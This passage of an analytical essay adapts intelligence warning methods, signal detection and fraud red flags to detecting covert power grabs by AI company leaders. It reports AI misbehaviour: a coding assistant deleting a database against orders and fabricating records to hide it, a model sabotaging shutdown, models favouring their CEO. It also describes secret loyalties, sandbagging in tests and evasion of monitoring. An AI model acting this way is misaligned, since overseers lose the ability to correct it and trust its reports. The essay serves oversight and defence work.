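# Spotting wrongdoing by AI lab leaders: warning intelligence, signal detection and fraud red flags

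## The problem and the three methods brought to it

Frontier AI developers, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A small group of executives runs each company, under a board of directors or a parent company, and they can abuse their position as executives anywhere can. Some researchers also fear that a leader could use the company's AI to take power that nobody granted, over the company or a whole country, and hide the attempt until it was too late to stop. An employee, board member or inspector would probably see only fragments of evidence, most of them with innocent explanations, and would have to decide whether they pointed to wrongdoing.

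People in other fields have dealt with similar problems for decades. Intelligence services look for signs of a surprise attack, radar operators had to tell aircraft from noise, and auditors look for managers who falsify accounts. Each group developed a method that is relevant to spotting wrongdoing by AI lab leaders.

### What the leaders control

Much of the worry comes from ordinary practices at these companies. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them to the public. As of April 2025 they did so months ahead, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a small research institute. Employees also get versions with few of the safety restrictions that customers face. So for a while only the company can use the strongest AI of its kind, and its senior people decide who may use it and for what. They also allocate computing power, which determines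 how many copies of a model can run and on whose projects.

AI lab leaders hire and dismiss the staff, and a growing part of the workforce consists of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures on these agents. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By November its Claude models were writing more than 90% of the code added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Chief executives, chief scientists, and safety officers and committees still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

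Outsiders learn how far agents have taken over the research when a company chooses to publish something, and each company picks its own measures.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that after authoritarian governments "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He listed their data centres, models, expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom he thought a company could try to brainwash. He gave no evidence that any company was planning this, but called for scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves.

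### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Seizing power has always taken many people. A general needs soldiers, a president needs officials, and a chief executive needs senior managers and a tolerant board. Any of these people can refuse to help, resign or expose the plan. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, and it names three risk factors.

One concern is an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders. If AI replaces employees and simply obeys the person at the top, nobody is left to object to an improper order. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state rely on generals and ministers, and that loyal AI could weaken that dependence.

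There is some recent evidence that AI systems favour the boss. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. Models that reported to the chief executive tilted their advice towards that person's private interest without being told to. Giving investment advice in a fictional company is very different from helping with a coup. The finding also weakens the case for suspecting a plot when an AI system favours the chief executive, because the bias may have arisen without one.

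Forethought's next factor is the *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users or owner. In the route that worries Forethought most, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the generation after. In this scenario, armies and governments eventually buy systems with this loyalty.

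According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers can already train secret loyalties into openly available models without detection by auditors who see only the models' answers. The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that looked up one particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Either of these last two behaviours could come from training data or a careless instruction rather than a leader's order.

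The last factor is exclusive access. Forethought expects developers to restrict the most dangerous capabilities (hacking, weapons design, political strategy) for good safety reasons, but expects that chief executives will be able to demand an exemption for themselves, citing productivity or legal liability. They could also steer extra computing power to their own projects and hide how good their AI was, for instance by having a secretly loyal model deliberately underperform in outside tests.

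The three factors reinforce one another, since a leader with an obedient workforce and the best AI is also best placed to plant a secret loyalty.

People disagree about how seriously to take all this. Forethought said in April 2025 that all the factors required AI far beyond what existed then, and that the first two also required AI to be in use inside governments and armies. AI has advanced quickly since. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But leading a research task is still well short of running a company without people.

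Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought report's three authors, is cautious about the company version of an AI-enabled coup. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he calls it "more of a speculative idea" than a coup by a head of state, because the only precedents are a few cases of rich American firms in poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". He also points to practical obstacles. A president can openly demand loyal AI and claim a right to it, but a company would have to hide the loyalty. Training records might survive, and someone might discover the loyalty five years later by running a new test on the stored model. Armies also check what they buy, and a plotter would somehow have to keep control of the hundreds of specialised systems they would be buying.

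The developers have also written rules against it. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the line that extends this to requests from Anthropic itself. These rules are a real obstacle to a leader who has only the ordinary model to work with, but a weaker one if the leader controls the training.

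A small circle wrote most of this literature. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, counts a few dozen people working on the risk that AI will concentrate power, and she also co-wrote the Forethought report. Agreement between these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Hadshar also lists forces that work against concentration, such as commercial competition that keeps good models in many hands, and says that the experts she has talked to disagree about which mechanism matters most.

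### Ordinary wrongdoing and a covert power grab

Two kinds of misconduct are easy to confuse. Ordinary executive wrongdoing includes deceiving a board, falsifying accounts or punishing an employee who complains. In a *covert power grab*, a company's leaders try to gain control they are not entitled to, over the company or beyond it, while hiding the attempt from staff, board and government.

Ordinary wrongdoing by company leaders is well documented. Enron's executives hid the energy company's debts until it collapsed in 2001. WorldCom's managers overstated the telephone company's profits by billions of dollars. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors. But no court, regulator or published inquiry has established that a covert power grab took place at an AI company.

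Researchers can check a proposed sign of accounting fraud against hundreds of known frauds, but they can't do this for a power grab at an AI developer. Any list of signs of a power grab therefore has to come from reasoning about how one would happen, or from analogy with other kinds of wrongdoing.

The two also overlap. A chief executive who misleads the board about a safety test might be protecting a product launch or preparing a grab for power, and the lie would look the same to a director. Proof of the lie is good grounds for acting on it, but it is much weaker evidence of a grab for power, because people deceive boards for many other reasons.

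### Who might notice

Employees are closest to the facts because they see training runs, access permissions and odd requests. Davidson thinks the easiest way to plant a secret loyalty would be for the team that gives a model its final character to collude with the team that tests it, so members of either team might notice wrongdoing by the other. He recommends keeping the two teams apart so that nobody can train a model to pass tests they have already read. But people are checking a smaller share of the work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

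Directors can demand explanations and can usually dismiss the chief executive, but most of what they know about the company comes from the people they are supposed to supervise. Financial auditors read the books and have a professional duty to consider fraud. A newer kind of auditor tests AI models for hidden aims, but Forethought worries that these auditors will have weaker AI than the company they examine and too little access to its training data. Regulators can compel answers where the law lets them, but otherwise they depend on what companies volunteer.

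So each of these people is likely to hold a different piece, and none of them the whole.

### Three methods for reading signs

*Indications and warning* is a method intelligence services use to decide what to watch for. It took shape in the United States during the Cold War, when analysts wanted to see an attack coming. They worked backwards from the feared act to the steps that would have to come before it. An *indicator* is a step someone would or might take in preparing the act, listed in advance as something to watch for. An *indication* is evidence that an indicator is occurring. For example, if the list includes "the chief executive gets access to a new model with the monitoring switched off", that is an indicator, and a log entry recording such access is an indication. An *anomaly* is any departure from what is normal in the organisation, whether or not it is on the list. Most anomalies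 mean nothing in particular, but some turn out to be steps that nobody thought to list.

Signal detection theory deals with how much weight to give a sign once somebody has seen it. It grew out of wartime work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft, and psychologists began using it in the 1950s to study perception. A household smoke detector illustrates all its basic ideas.

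If a smoke detector rings during a fire, that is a hit, and if it stays silent, that is a miss. If it rings over burnt toast, that is a false alarm. The *base rate* is how common fires are, regardless of whether the detector rings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector rings in 95 of every 100 fires and on one of every 100 days without a fire. It is a good detector, since it is 95 times as likely to ring on a day with a fire as on a day without one. Yet the household will hear three or four false alarms a year and may never have a fire. Nearly all the alarms will be false because fires are so rare.

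For wrongdoing by leaders, the *base rate* is how common the wrongdoing is before any sign has been seen. The *hit rate* is the share of guilty cases in which a sign appears, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases in which it appears. The *likelihood ratio* is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, or how many times more likely the sign is if the suspicion is true than if it is false (95 for the detector). A *miss* is wrongdoing that happens without an alarm.

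People tend to forget the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example of the chief executive with unmonitored access, one has to ask both how many plotters would want that access and how many honest chief executives would want it, to save time or to keep a product secret. At present nobody has measured either number.

The theory also separates how good the evidence is from what to do about it. The *alarm threshold* is the strength of evidence at which a given response becomes worthwhile. Looking into the kitchen takes little effort, so any ring of the alarm is enough. Calling the fire brigade requires a smell of smoke as well. In a company, reporting to the government would likewise have a much higher threshold than quietly asking a colleague a question.

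Audit research has a stock of real cases, which the other two methods lack. Auditors use the term *red flag* for a circumstance or behaviour thought to go with fraud, such as a manager who overrides the controls or a company under heavy pressure to hit a profit target. They drew up long lists of red flags, largely from experience, and researchers then compared companies where fraud had come to light with similar companies where it had not. The comparison shows which of the supposed signs are actually more common in the fraud cases, a question that is narrower than the intelligence analyst's and easier to test.

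The definitions and arithmetic behind these methods are well established, but applying them to the leaders of AI companies is new and untested. There seems to be no published warning framework aimed at those leaders. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) comes closest, applying indications and warning to AI systems that escape human control.

### The case against watching

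A sceptic will say that this kind of watching poisons a workplace. A competent manager does most of what a plotter would do: limit access to a powerful model, move computing power to a favoured project, tell people only what they need to know, and part with a colleague who keeps objecting. Forethought expects a power-seeking executive to use security and productivity as excuses, but an honest executive would give the same reasons. Staff who are given a list of sinister signs will start to find them. Managers who feel watched may then become more secretive, which produces more signs. Anyone with a grudge could also use the list to make accusations.

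These costs are real, and any method has to account for them. But people at AI companies already become suspicious without a list of indicators, by swapping stories and reading motives into reorganisations. Nobody knows how often these suspicions are false alarms, because nobody has asked how often the same things happen under honest management. Writing down the indicators and setting a threshold beforehand makes it harder to treat whatever a disliked executive just did as a warning sign, or to jump from a hunch to an accusation.

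Intelligence analysts had to learn this restraint. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public sources, credits them with reaching a principle of self-correction "through hard experience", and warns that analysts of AI risk are especially prone to getting locked into a single framework. People who use lists of indicators run the same risk. Someone who has spent months looking for a power grab will be slow to conclude that it was a reorganisation, and a made-up likelihood ratio can make a grudge look like a precise estimate. The method restrains suspicion only if the people using it look as hard for innocent explanations as for guilty ones.

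## Building a list of warning signs from a feared scenario

Intelligence services watching for war learned to start with the attack they feared and work back to a written list of the steps that would come before it. Anyone who suspects a covert power grab could do the same, rather than collecting whatever looks odd and asking what it adds up to.

*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes the method from its author's own experience. Grabo was a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and worked on warning of attack from 1949 onwards. She wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook for other analysts, and a shorter public version came out three decades later.

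### Where the lists came from

Around 1948, American intelligence agencies began listing actions that the Soviet Union might take before starting a war. The early lists treated the communist countries as one bloc. During the 1950s analysts wrote special lists for places such as Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, and later they separated the Soviet Union from China because the two had different armed forces and different habits. Analysts also made the entries more specific, splitting "mobilisation of manpower" into a dozen or more items that a person in the field could look for.

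Grabo names three sources for the entries. The general ones come from logic and long precedent, since any army about to attack has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give an order. Knowledge of the particular enemy's doctrine makes the entries more specific, because officers tend to do what their staff college taught them. Evidence of how the enemy behaved in a recent crisis is just as valuable but harder to get. She preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because otherwise analysts could not be sure that what they had seen was preparation for war. Analysts refined their lists for the Soviet Union and its allies after one such case, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

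She expected even a major crisis to involve only a fraction of the entries on the list, and analysts to see only a fraction of those. Every crisis also brought steps nobody had listed. She thought ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would. Much of the benefit came from writing the list, which forced analysts to think through in detail how an attack would happen.

### Why the list comes before the evidence

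People in the field need to know what to look for, which is reason enough to write the list early. But Grabo was more worried about judgement, and she describes one crisis after another in which analysts had the evidence and did not believe it. In the mid-1950s, an intelligent and experienced supervisor resisted for weeks the conclusion that the Soviet Union was about to send arms to the Middle East, because the Soviets had never exported arms outside the communist world.

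She also cites social scientists who found that people fit unwelcome information into the theory they already hold or dismiss it as irrelevant. Once people have ruled an event out, they need a great deal of unambiguous evidence to admit that it is possible. Writing the list beforehand lets them agree on what will count as evidence before anyone has a position to defend. In a company, this would matter most with a popular leader, whose admirers will find a charitable explanation for almost anything unless they agreed in advance that it belonged on the list.

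Analysts also had to keep old items. Preparations for war often went back months, and a report that looked doubtful or ridiculous on arrival could make sense once other pieces came in. Grabo observed that every crisis is made up of anomalies, though not every anomaly leads to a crisis. She recommended keeping a chronology, a dated record of everything that might bear on the danger, with rumours marked as rumours. Each entry goes under the date of the event, not the date the report arrived, because steps that follow from one decision tend to begin at about the same time.

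She found that evidence often thinned out as an attack got closer, the opposite of what most people expect. Armies moved divisions and stockpiled supplies weeks or months ahead, in view of anyone who was looking. The last steps were meetings, inspections, issuing ammunition and giving the order, and outsiders rarely saw any of these. Analysts who read only the latest reports could mistake the drop in evidence for good news.

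A power grab at an AI company would probably follow the same pattern. Collecting permissions and weakening checks would take time and involve other people, but using a model that already had a secret loyalty might take a single instruction. So a quiet month is not reassuring if it follows a series of worrying changes in who controls what.

### What makes a good indicator

A step can be essential to a plot and still make a poor indicator. Trainers now often teach analysts to apply five tests to each candidate indicator.

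An indicator should be *observable*, meaning that somebody who could report it can see it. A chief executive's decision to seize power is not observable, but whoever administers permissions can see the chief executive receive ones that the access policy reserves for the security team. An indicator should also be *valid*, meaning that it has a real connection with the feared act. Rudeness to staff is not a valid indicator, because a plotter doesn't need to be rude. Finally, it should be *reliable*, so that two people looking at the same events would agree on whether it had happened. They might disagree about whether the culture had become secretive, but they could easily establish whether the board had stopped receiving test results it received last year.

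An indicator should also be *stable*, keeping the same meaning long enough for people to compare one year with the next. This is difficult at AI companies, where a volume of agent activity that would have alarmed a security team in 2025 may be normal by the end of 2026. Last, an indicator should be *unique*, pointing to the feared act and little else.

Uniqueness is the hardest test to pass, because honest managers also do most of what a plotter would do early on. For any alarming step, Grabo asked how often it had happened in peacetime, including during crises that did not lead to war. The likelihood ratio measures much the same thing. She rejected the saying that all indicators are ambiguous. Some steps, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders in the field, practically never happened except before a war.

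Analysts also keep a second list of signs that the feared act is not under way. These are necessary steps that an attacker has not taken, or moves that make an attack harder, such as sending experienced troops home. For an AI company, the second list might include a chief executive who gives up special access when a project ends, outside testers who choose their own tests and see the training records, and monitoring staff who report directly to the board.

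Analysts can mistake a lack of reports for evidence that nothing is happening. An analyst who writes "no evidence of mobilisation" may have had no source near a barracks, so Grabo wanted analysts to distinguish signs that somebody had looked for and not found from signs that nobody could have seen. Likewise, an employee who cannot see the permission records has no basis for saying that the permissions are normal.

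The other trap is that an opponent can fake negative signs. As part of a deception plan in the days before it attacked Egypt in June 1967, Israel gave several thousand soldiers weekend leave, and its defence minister said publicly that the country would rely on diplomacy for the present. A negative sign therefore deserves weight in proportion to what the person giving it sacrifices. A chief executive gives up nothing by making a speech in favour of oversight, but a good deal by handing the board a power that the chief executive cannot take back.

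### Turning a takeover story into a list

Applying the method to an AI company requires a feared scenario detailed enough to break into steps. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, has published one about a takeover by a chief executive.

The story takes place in 2027 and 2028 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where AI agents already do most of the research. The chief executive believes the government is about to wake up to what AI can do and push him aside. He consults an internal model, which refuses nothing and keeps no record of the conversation, about planting a secret loyalty. Over about a month he gathers administrative permissions. He gets the remaining access from a few submissive employees by telling them he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. Monitoring lapses for a time, the loyalty goes into the next model, and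 that model passes it on to its successor.

The government then sets up an oversight committee, but too late to matter. The company uses competition with China to persuade the government to merge rival projects into the company's own. By the end, the chief executive is the power behind the president.

Team members' guesses at the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI does not take over first. This tenfold range shows how little anyone knows. The scenario also depends on assumptions that could easily be false. Developers must be able to give an AI the goals they intend even though nobody can reliably check what goals it has, and the team admits that these two conditions fit together awkwardly. One company must also be well ahead of the rest, and its chief executive must want power badly enough to take it.

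The table below divides the story into six steps, which come from the AI Futures Project. The signs and innocent explanations are a new, untested application of the intelligence method.

| Step in the story | What a colleague could notice | Commonest innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive uses a powerful internal model with no restrictions and no records | An exemption from the logging that applies to everyone else | Confidential legal, personnel or merger work |
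| He collects permissions beyond his role | His account on access lists where no executive's account used to be | Convenience, or a past emergency that nobody tidied up after |
| He asks a few employees for more access and tells them to keep quiet | Requests that skip the usual approver, for a reason that nobody may check | A genuine investigation of spying or leaks |
| Monitoring lapses while a model is in training | A gap in the records, or an alert that someone closes without explanation | Maintenance, a software fault, or fatigue with false alarms |
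| A model with the hidden loyalty goes into use | Testers with less time or less freedom to choose their tests; a model that handles questions about the chief executive oddly | Deadline pressure; biased training data |
| The company seeks control of its rivals' computing power | Proposals to government that leave one person with the final say | Sincere worry about national security, or ordinary commercial ambition |

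Every row has a believable innocent explanation, which will usually be the true one, but some rows are more useful than others. The last row is close to worthless as evidence of a secret plot, because companies routinely lobby for advantage and do it fairly openly. The lapse in monitoring is much better evidence, because an engineer can check whether any maintenance took place that night.

The earlier rows also matter more than the later ones. In the story, rival chief executives become suspicious and win the right to have their own AI systems audit OpenBrain's model. The audit finds nothing because the model is by then too capable for weaker systems to catch, and officials dismiss the rivals' continuing doubts as envy. This is a more extreme case of the thinning-out of signs described earlier.

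A list taken from a single story will have blind spots. The AI Futures Project warns against anchoring on its scenario and sketches others. A chief executive might leave the company's written rules for its model vague about whom the model ultimately serves, so that its loyalty is partly visible and the people who notice either approve or feel powerless. Or a few people might keep the best AI for themselves and need no hidden loyalty. Someone drawing up a real list would work through several such stories and give priority to steps that recur, such as exclusive access to the strongest model.

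### The nearest published framework watches the AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published their loss-of-control framework in February 2026 after holding four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, conducting interviews and simulating two crises.

They chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a wrong goal learned in training) and drift (a gradual loss of good behaviour). They then collected indications from experiments and real use. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated orders to change nothing, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide what it had done. In early trials by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown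 mechanism 79 times out of 100. Clearer instructions made sabotage less common, though some models still did it.

The framework has warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 is normal operation, with no signs anywhere. At level 1 the signs appear only in research settings, at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 the incidents form consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control have failed and correction no longer works. Levels 3 and 4 also depend partly on how many indicators appear together in one system. The paper leaves open which level applies today, but it cites incidents from real use, so by its own definitions the level would seem to be at least 2.

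They acknowledge that future systems may go wrong in ways nobody has listed, that a dangerous system may already be in wide use by the time anyone declares level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond.

Several parts of this framework would stop working if someone applied it to a chief executive instead of an AI system. Researchers can run a model thousands of times in a fake environment to see whether it deceives, but they can't test an executive that way. The warning levels track how far incidents have spread, whereas a covert power grab would be one plot at one company and could succeed without a second incident anywhere.

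The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply to leaders. If an AI agent takes computing power, the company can compare what it took with what the company allowed. But the chief executive usually decides what is allowed, so a colleague judging the chief executive's use of computing power needs a standard that the leader did not set alone, such as a board resolution, a published safety policy or the law.

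A company has good reason to find out whether its AI is misbehaving, and it pays people to look. Those people work for the company's leaders, so if they start watching the leaders, the leaders can read the list of warning signs, set the alarm threshold and dismiss the analyst. False alarms also do more harm when they are about a person, because they can ruin a career, whereas a false alarm about a model mostly wastes engineers' time.

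The two kinds of list overlap in one case. The AI Futures Project notes that a chief executive seizing power with loyal AI would look much the same from outside as an AI exploiting a chief executive whom it will later turn on. So if a monitor catches a model hiding its actions, investigators shouldn't assume that the model was acting on its own, and they shouldn't report their findings only to the chief executive.

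### What carries over to an AI company

Grabo thought that an extraordinary build-up of military capability was likely to be the best single sign of what an enemy would do. Calling up half a million reservists is expensive and disrupts ordinary life, and governments have cheaper ways to bluff. This part of the method works least well for AI companies, because they build up capability every day. They buy chips, train stronger models and hand work to agents as part of their normal business, so a warning sign based on rapid growth in capability would be present all the time.

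Who controls the growth can still be a warning sign. A project with its own computing power, a staff that answers only to the chief executive and an exemption from the usual review is less common than growth through the ordinary budget, though it is not rare, because companies often wall off secret products. Before a real war, an army does things that it never does on exercise, and an insider can look for the same kind of difference by asking what a secret product launch would never require. Hiding a product from competitors means keeping it from most of the staff, but not normally from the board or the people who test models for hidden aims.

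The lack of any past case is nearly as serious a problem. A list of warning signs can draw on logic, an opponent's doctrine and its conduct in earlier crises, but only logic is fully available here. Nobody has a known doctrine for seizing power with AI, though companies publish documents on how they intend to behave, and a colleague can notice departures from them. There are no earlier crises to study, and Grabo held that no amount of theory replaces watching what an opponent actually does. Coups and corporate frauds offer analogies, but those plotters had to work through people, and someone using AI might need fewer of them.

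She also thought it ridiculous to expect intelligence services to predict coups, because a few people, or sometimes one person, plot them in secret. This is a serious objection, since a covert power grab is more like a coup than an invasion. An insider at an AI company is much closer than the foreign analysts she had in mind, but that answers only part of the objection. The plot at OpenBrain also involves permissions, training runs and other people's help, which leave more traces than a conversation between two colonels.

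Even close access does not guarantee warning, however. When East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961, it surprised the West almost completely, although Western intelligence had better access there than anywhere else in the communist world. According to Grabo, the analysts had studied the evidence carefully and missed nothing obvious, but the evidence pointed to a milder measure, closing the border around the city.

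Her questions about an enemy's intentions apply to AI companies better than her military signs do. She asked whether the leaders were committed to the goal, whether force could achieve it, whether they had the forces, whether their other options had run out, and whether the risk was tolerable. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, every answer was yes. The questions worked less well for the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, a move so risky that she could explain it only as a gross miscalculation. For an AI company, the question about other options is probably the most useful. A chief executive with secure, lawful control has less reason to plot than one who expects a board or government to take that control away, as OpenBrain's chief executive does.

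*Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (Kimmelman, 2017), a master's thesis by a New York police lieutenant, goes further and argues that warning should focus on individual people. It borrows five headings from the US Army's special operations command: motive, conditions, opportunity, triggers and trajectory. They are easy to fill in for OpenBrain, where the chief executive fears losing control, the company runs on AI, and growing interest from the White House prompts him to act. They would be almost as easy to fill in for an innocent executive facing regulation. Headings like these can help an investigator make sense of a suspicion that already has some evidence behind it, but they are a poor way to generate one.

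The method also has no proven record that an AI company could rely on. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found surprisingly little agreement within the US intelligence community on what warning is, and no underlying theory of how to do it. One principle it drew from the literature and from practitioners is that warning focuses on what is possible over what is probable. That makes sense for an intelligence service facing a known adversary, but in a company whose leaders are most likely innocent, it would make everyone a suspect.

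### How a leader could escape the list

Soviet generals could guess what Western analysts were watching for, and a lab's chief executive could probably read the list of warning signs. Grabo's chapter on deception suggests that an attempt to mislead the people watching would probably work. She relies on a 1969 study of surprise in war by Barton Whaley, who found that deceivers almost always succeeded, even against victims skilled in deception themselves, and that they needed only a handful of old tricks.

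One of the oldest warning signs is the cover story, an innocent explanation for preparations that nobody could hide. Armies usually say that their troops are on manoeuvres. In July and August 1968, as the Soviet Union prepared to invade Czechoslovakia and put down its reform movement, it announced a series of exercises in its western regions and in Eastern Europe. No genuine exercises took place, and the only activity was the mobilisation and deployment of troops for the invasion.

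Western intelligence had long expected the Soviet Union to use this pretext, but it still partly worked. American analysts had plenty of good evidence and reported that the troops could invade, but they put off judging whether the troops would, apparently hoping for something more definite. After the Soviet Union reached a shaky agreement with Czechoslovakia in early August, the analysts' reports put less stress on the danger, even though the force was still growing. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

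Even a false cover story can alert observers to the activity it is meant to disguise. American intelligence had missed the Soviet call-up of reservists in May, and it recognised the July mobilisation largely because of the Soviet announcements.

At OpenBrain, the confidential investigation serves the same purpose as the exercises. It explains the strange requests, builds on a real event (the company recently discovered Chinese spies), and gives everyone a reason not to discuss the requests with each other. It also helps to get honest people involved, since the employees who grant the access may well believe they are protecting the company. Grabo gives military parallels. Before the 1956 attack on Suez, for example, the British military staff did not know that Britain and France had a secret arrangement with Israel.

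Colleagues can test a cover story without accusing anyone by asking what else should be true if the story is true. Troops gathered for an exercise, for example, should go home when it ends. A real investigation into spying would normally have a case file, a lawyer or security officer in charge, and a date when the special access expires. Grabo told analysts to focus on what the enemy's forces were able to do, whatever explanation came with them. In a company, the equivalent is to focus on the access itself. If the access outlasts the reason given for it, either the reason was false or someone was careless, and somebody should find out which.

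A patient leader could also move so slowly that nothing looked like a change, because people judge what is normal by recent experience. A one-week exemption might be extended to a quarter and, after a year, written into the policy. Similarly, some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 had mobilised and moved up to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited there for over three months, long enough that their presence could come to seem normal.

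Repeated alarms dull people in a similar way. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times, and a senior officer in German counterintelligence warned the Dutch of nearly every date. When the officer gave them the right date, in May 1940, they did not put their forces on alert. Grabo concluded that analysts should say whether an attack was being prepared and avoid naming the day.

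Slow change is especially easy to miss at AI companies because normal practice there shifts quickly for legitimate reasons. Anthropic handed so much research to its own model within six months of 2026 that a project with hardly any human review might have been an anomaly there in February and routine by August. The remedy is to record, on a given date, who can alter a model's training, who can switch off monitoring and who reports to the board, and later to compare current arrangements with that record rather than with last month's. Many of the differences will be sensible, so it helps to note who decided on each change and why.

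AI can also leave wrongdoing with few human witnesses. At the end of July 1968 Soviet troops began moving into Poland as a reserve for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The first news came mainly from tourists and other travellers who happened to be on the same roads, and who made about half a dozen reports within three days. The planners could not have kept every bystander from noticing. At OpenBrain there are hardly any bystanders, because AI agents do the work and AI monitors check it. The company set up the monitors mainly to catch spies and hackers, and secondarily to catch misbehaving AI, but not to watch the chief executive. The AI Futures Project suggests that a small group might succeed more easily than one person, partly because it leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, but also that powerful AI may make human allies largely unnecessary.

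Automation can make a plot easier to detect in some ways. Computer records can be far more complete than a traveller's memory, provided that someone other than the leader controls them. Colleagues can also see when AI replaces people. If AI takes over checking the leaders' own access, that change belongs on the list of warning signs, even though the reason will usually be to save money.

### The signs that are hardest to avoid

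A leader who has read the list can easily give up matters of style, such as boasting about power or promoting only admirers, but it is much harder to give up something the plan requires. The plot at OpenBrain requires influence over a model's training that no single person is supposed to have, and it requires others to become less able to check that training. A list for an AI company should therefore give most attention to new power over training or testing that ends up with one person, and to any check that gets weaker, whether a log, a test team or the board's right to information. These changes are the nearest equivalent to the costly military steps that analysts trusted most. They tend to annoy competent staff and often need somebody's signature.

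Keeping the list secret mainly protects indicators that a plotter could easily avoid, and those are of little use anyway. Other indicators are signs of steps the plan requires, so a leader who knows about them can avoid them only by abandoning the plan or finding a slower and riskier route. An honest executive who has seen the list can also avoid looking guilty by accident, or explain an awkward decision before anybody asks.

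Even a step that the plot depends on is visible only if the company's rules make it so. If the chief executive already has wide permissions and nobody has to countersign a change to the monitoring, the plot can go ahead without a single unusual event. The AI Futures Project says that inadequate monitoring and security were key to its fictional plot. It recommends tamper-proof oversight of every employee, in independent layers, so that ideally no one person or AI understands the whole system. It also suggests that in a company with better security, limits on access would apply to the chief executive too, and sensitive access would need approval from several people. Besides helping to prevent wrongdoing, such rules produce evidence of it, because a leader has to ask someone, break a rule or get the rule changed, and in each case there is a good chance that somebody else will know.

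## How rare the wrongdoing is and how much one sign can show

Suppose an insider finds a log entry showing that the chief executive has used a new model with monitoring switched off. In the OpenBrain story this is an early step in the plot, but honest executives do it too. The insider can use Bayes' rule to work out how worried to be, if they know the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

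The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

### One sign, worked through

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of chief executives at AI companies are preparing a covert power grab, and that 60% of those plotters and 10% of the honest chief executives get unmonitored access to a new model. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. For a chief executive who gets this access, the odds of being a plotter rise from 1:99 to 6:99, which is a probability of 6 in 105, or about 5.7%.

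Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 chief executives, 10 are plotters, and 6 of those have the access. Of the 990 honest ones, 99 also have it. So 99 of the 105 people an insider might reasonably suspect are innocent.

If only 0.1% of chief executives are plotting, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 6 to 999, a probability of about 0.6%. The sign still multiplies the odds by six, but the starting odds are much lower. People often hear that 60% of plotters do something and conclude that someone who does it is 60% likely to be a plotter, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

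The absence of a sign is also evidence. In the example, 40% of plotters and 90% of honest executives have no such access, so finding none lowers a 1% probability of plotting to about 0.45%. This is modest reassurance, and it applies only to someone who could have seen the access if it existed.

A sign's false-alarm rate limits how much it can show. Even if every plotter got unmonitored access, the ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate would rise only to 10, and a 1% suspicion would become about 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5%, with the hit rate still at 60%, would raise the same suspicion to about 11%. An insider judging a sign should therefore spend most of the effort finding out how often honest leaders do the same thing.

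A sign would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to raise a 1% suspicion to an even chance, and a ratio of 999 to do the same for a 0.1% suspicion. Hardly anything a chief executive does is such strong evidence. Several signs together can be strong enough if they are independent. Even a probability of 5.7% may justify a quiet question.

### How common corporate fraud is

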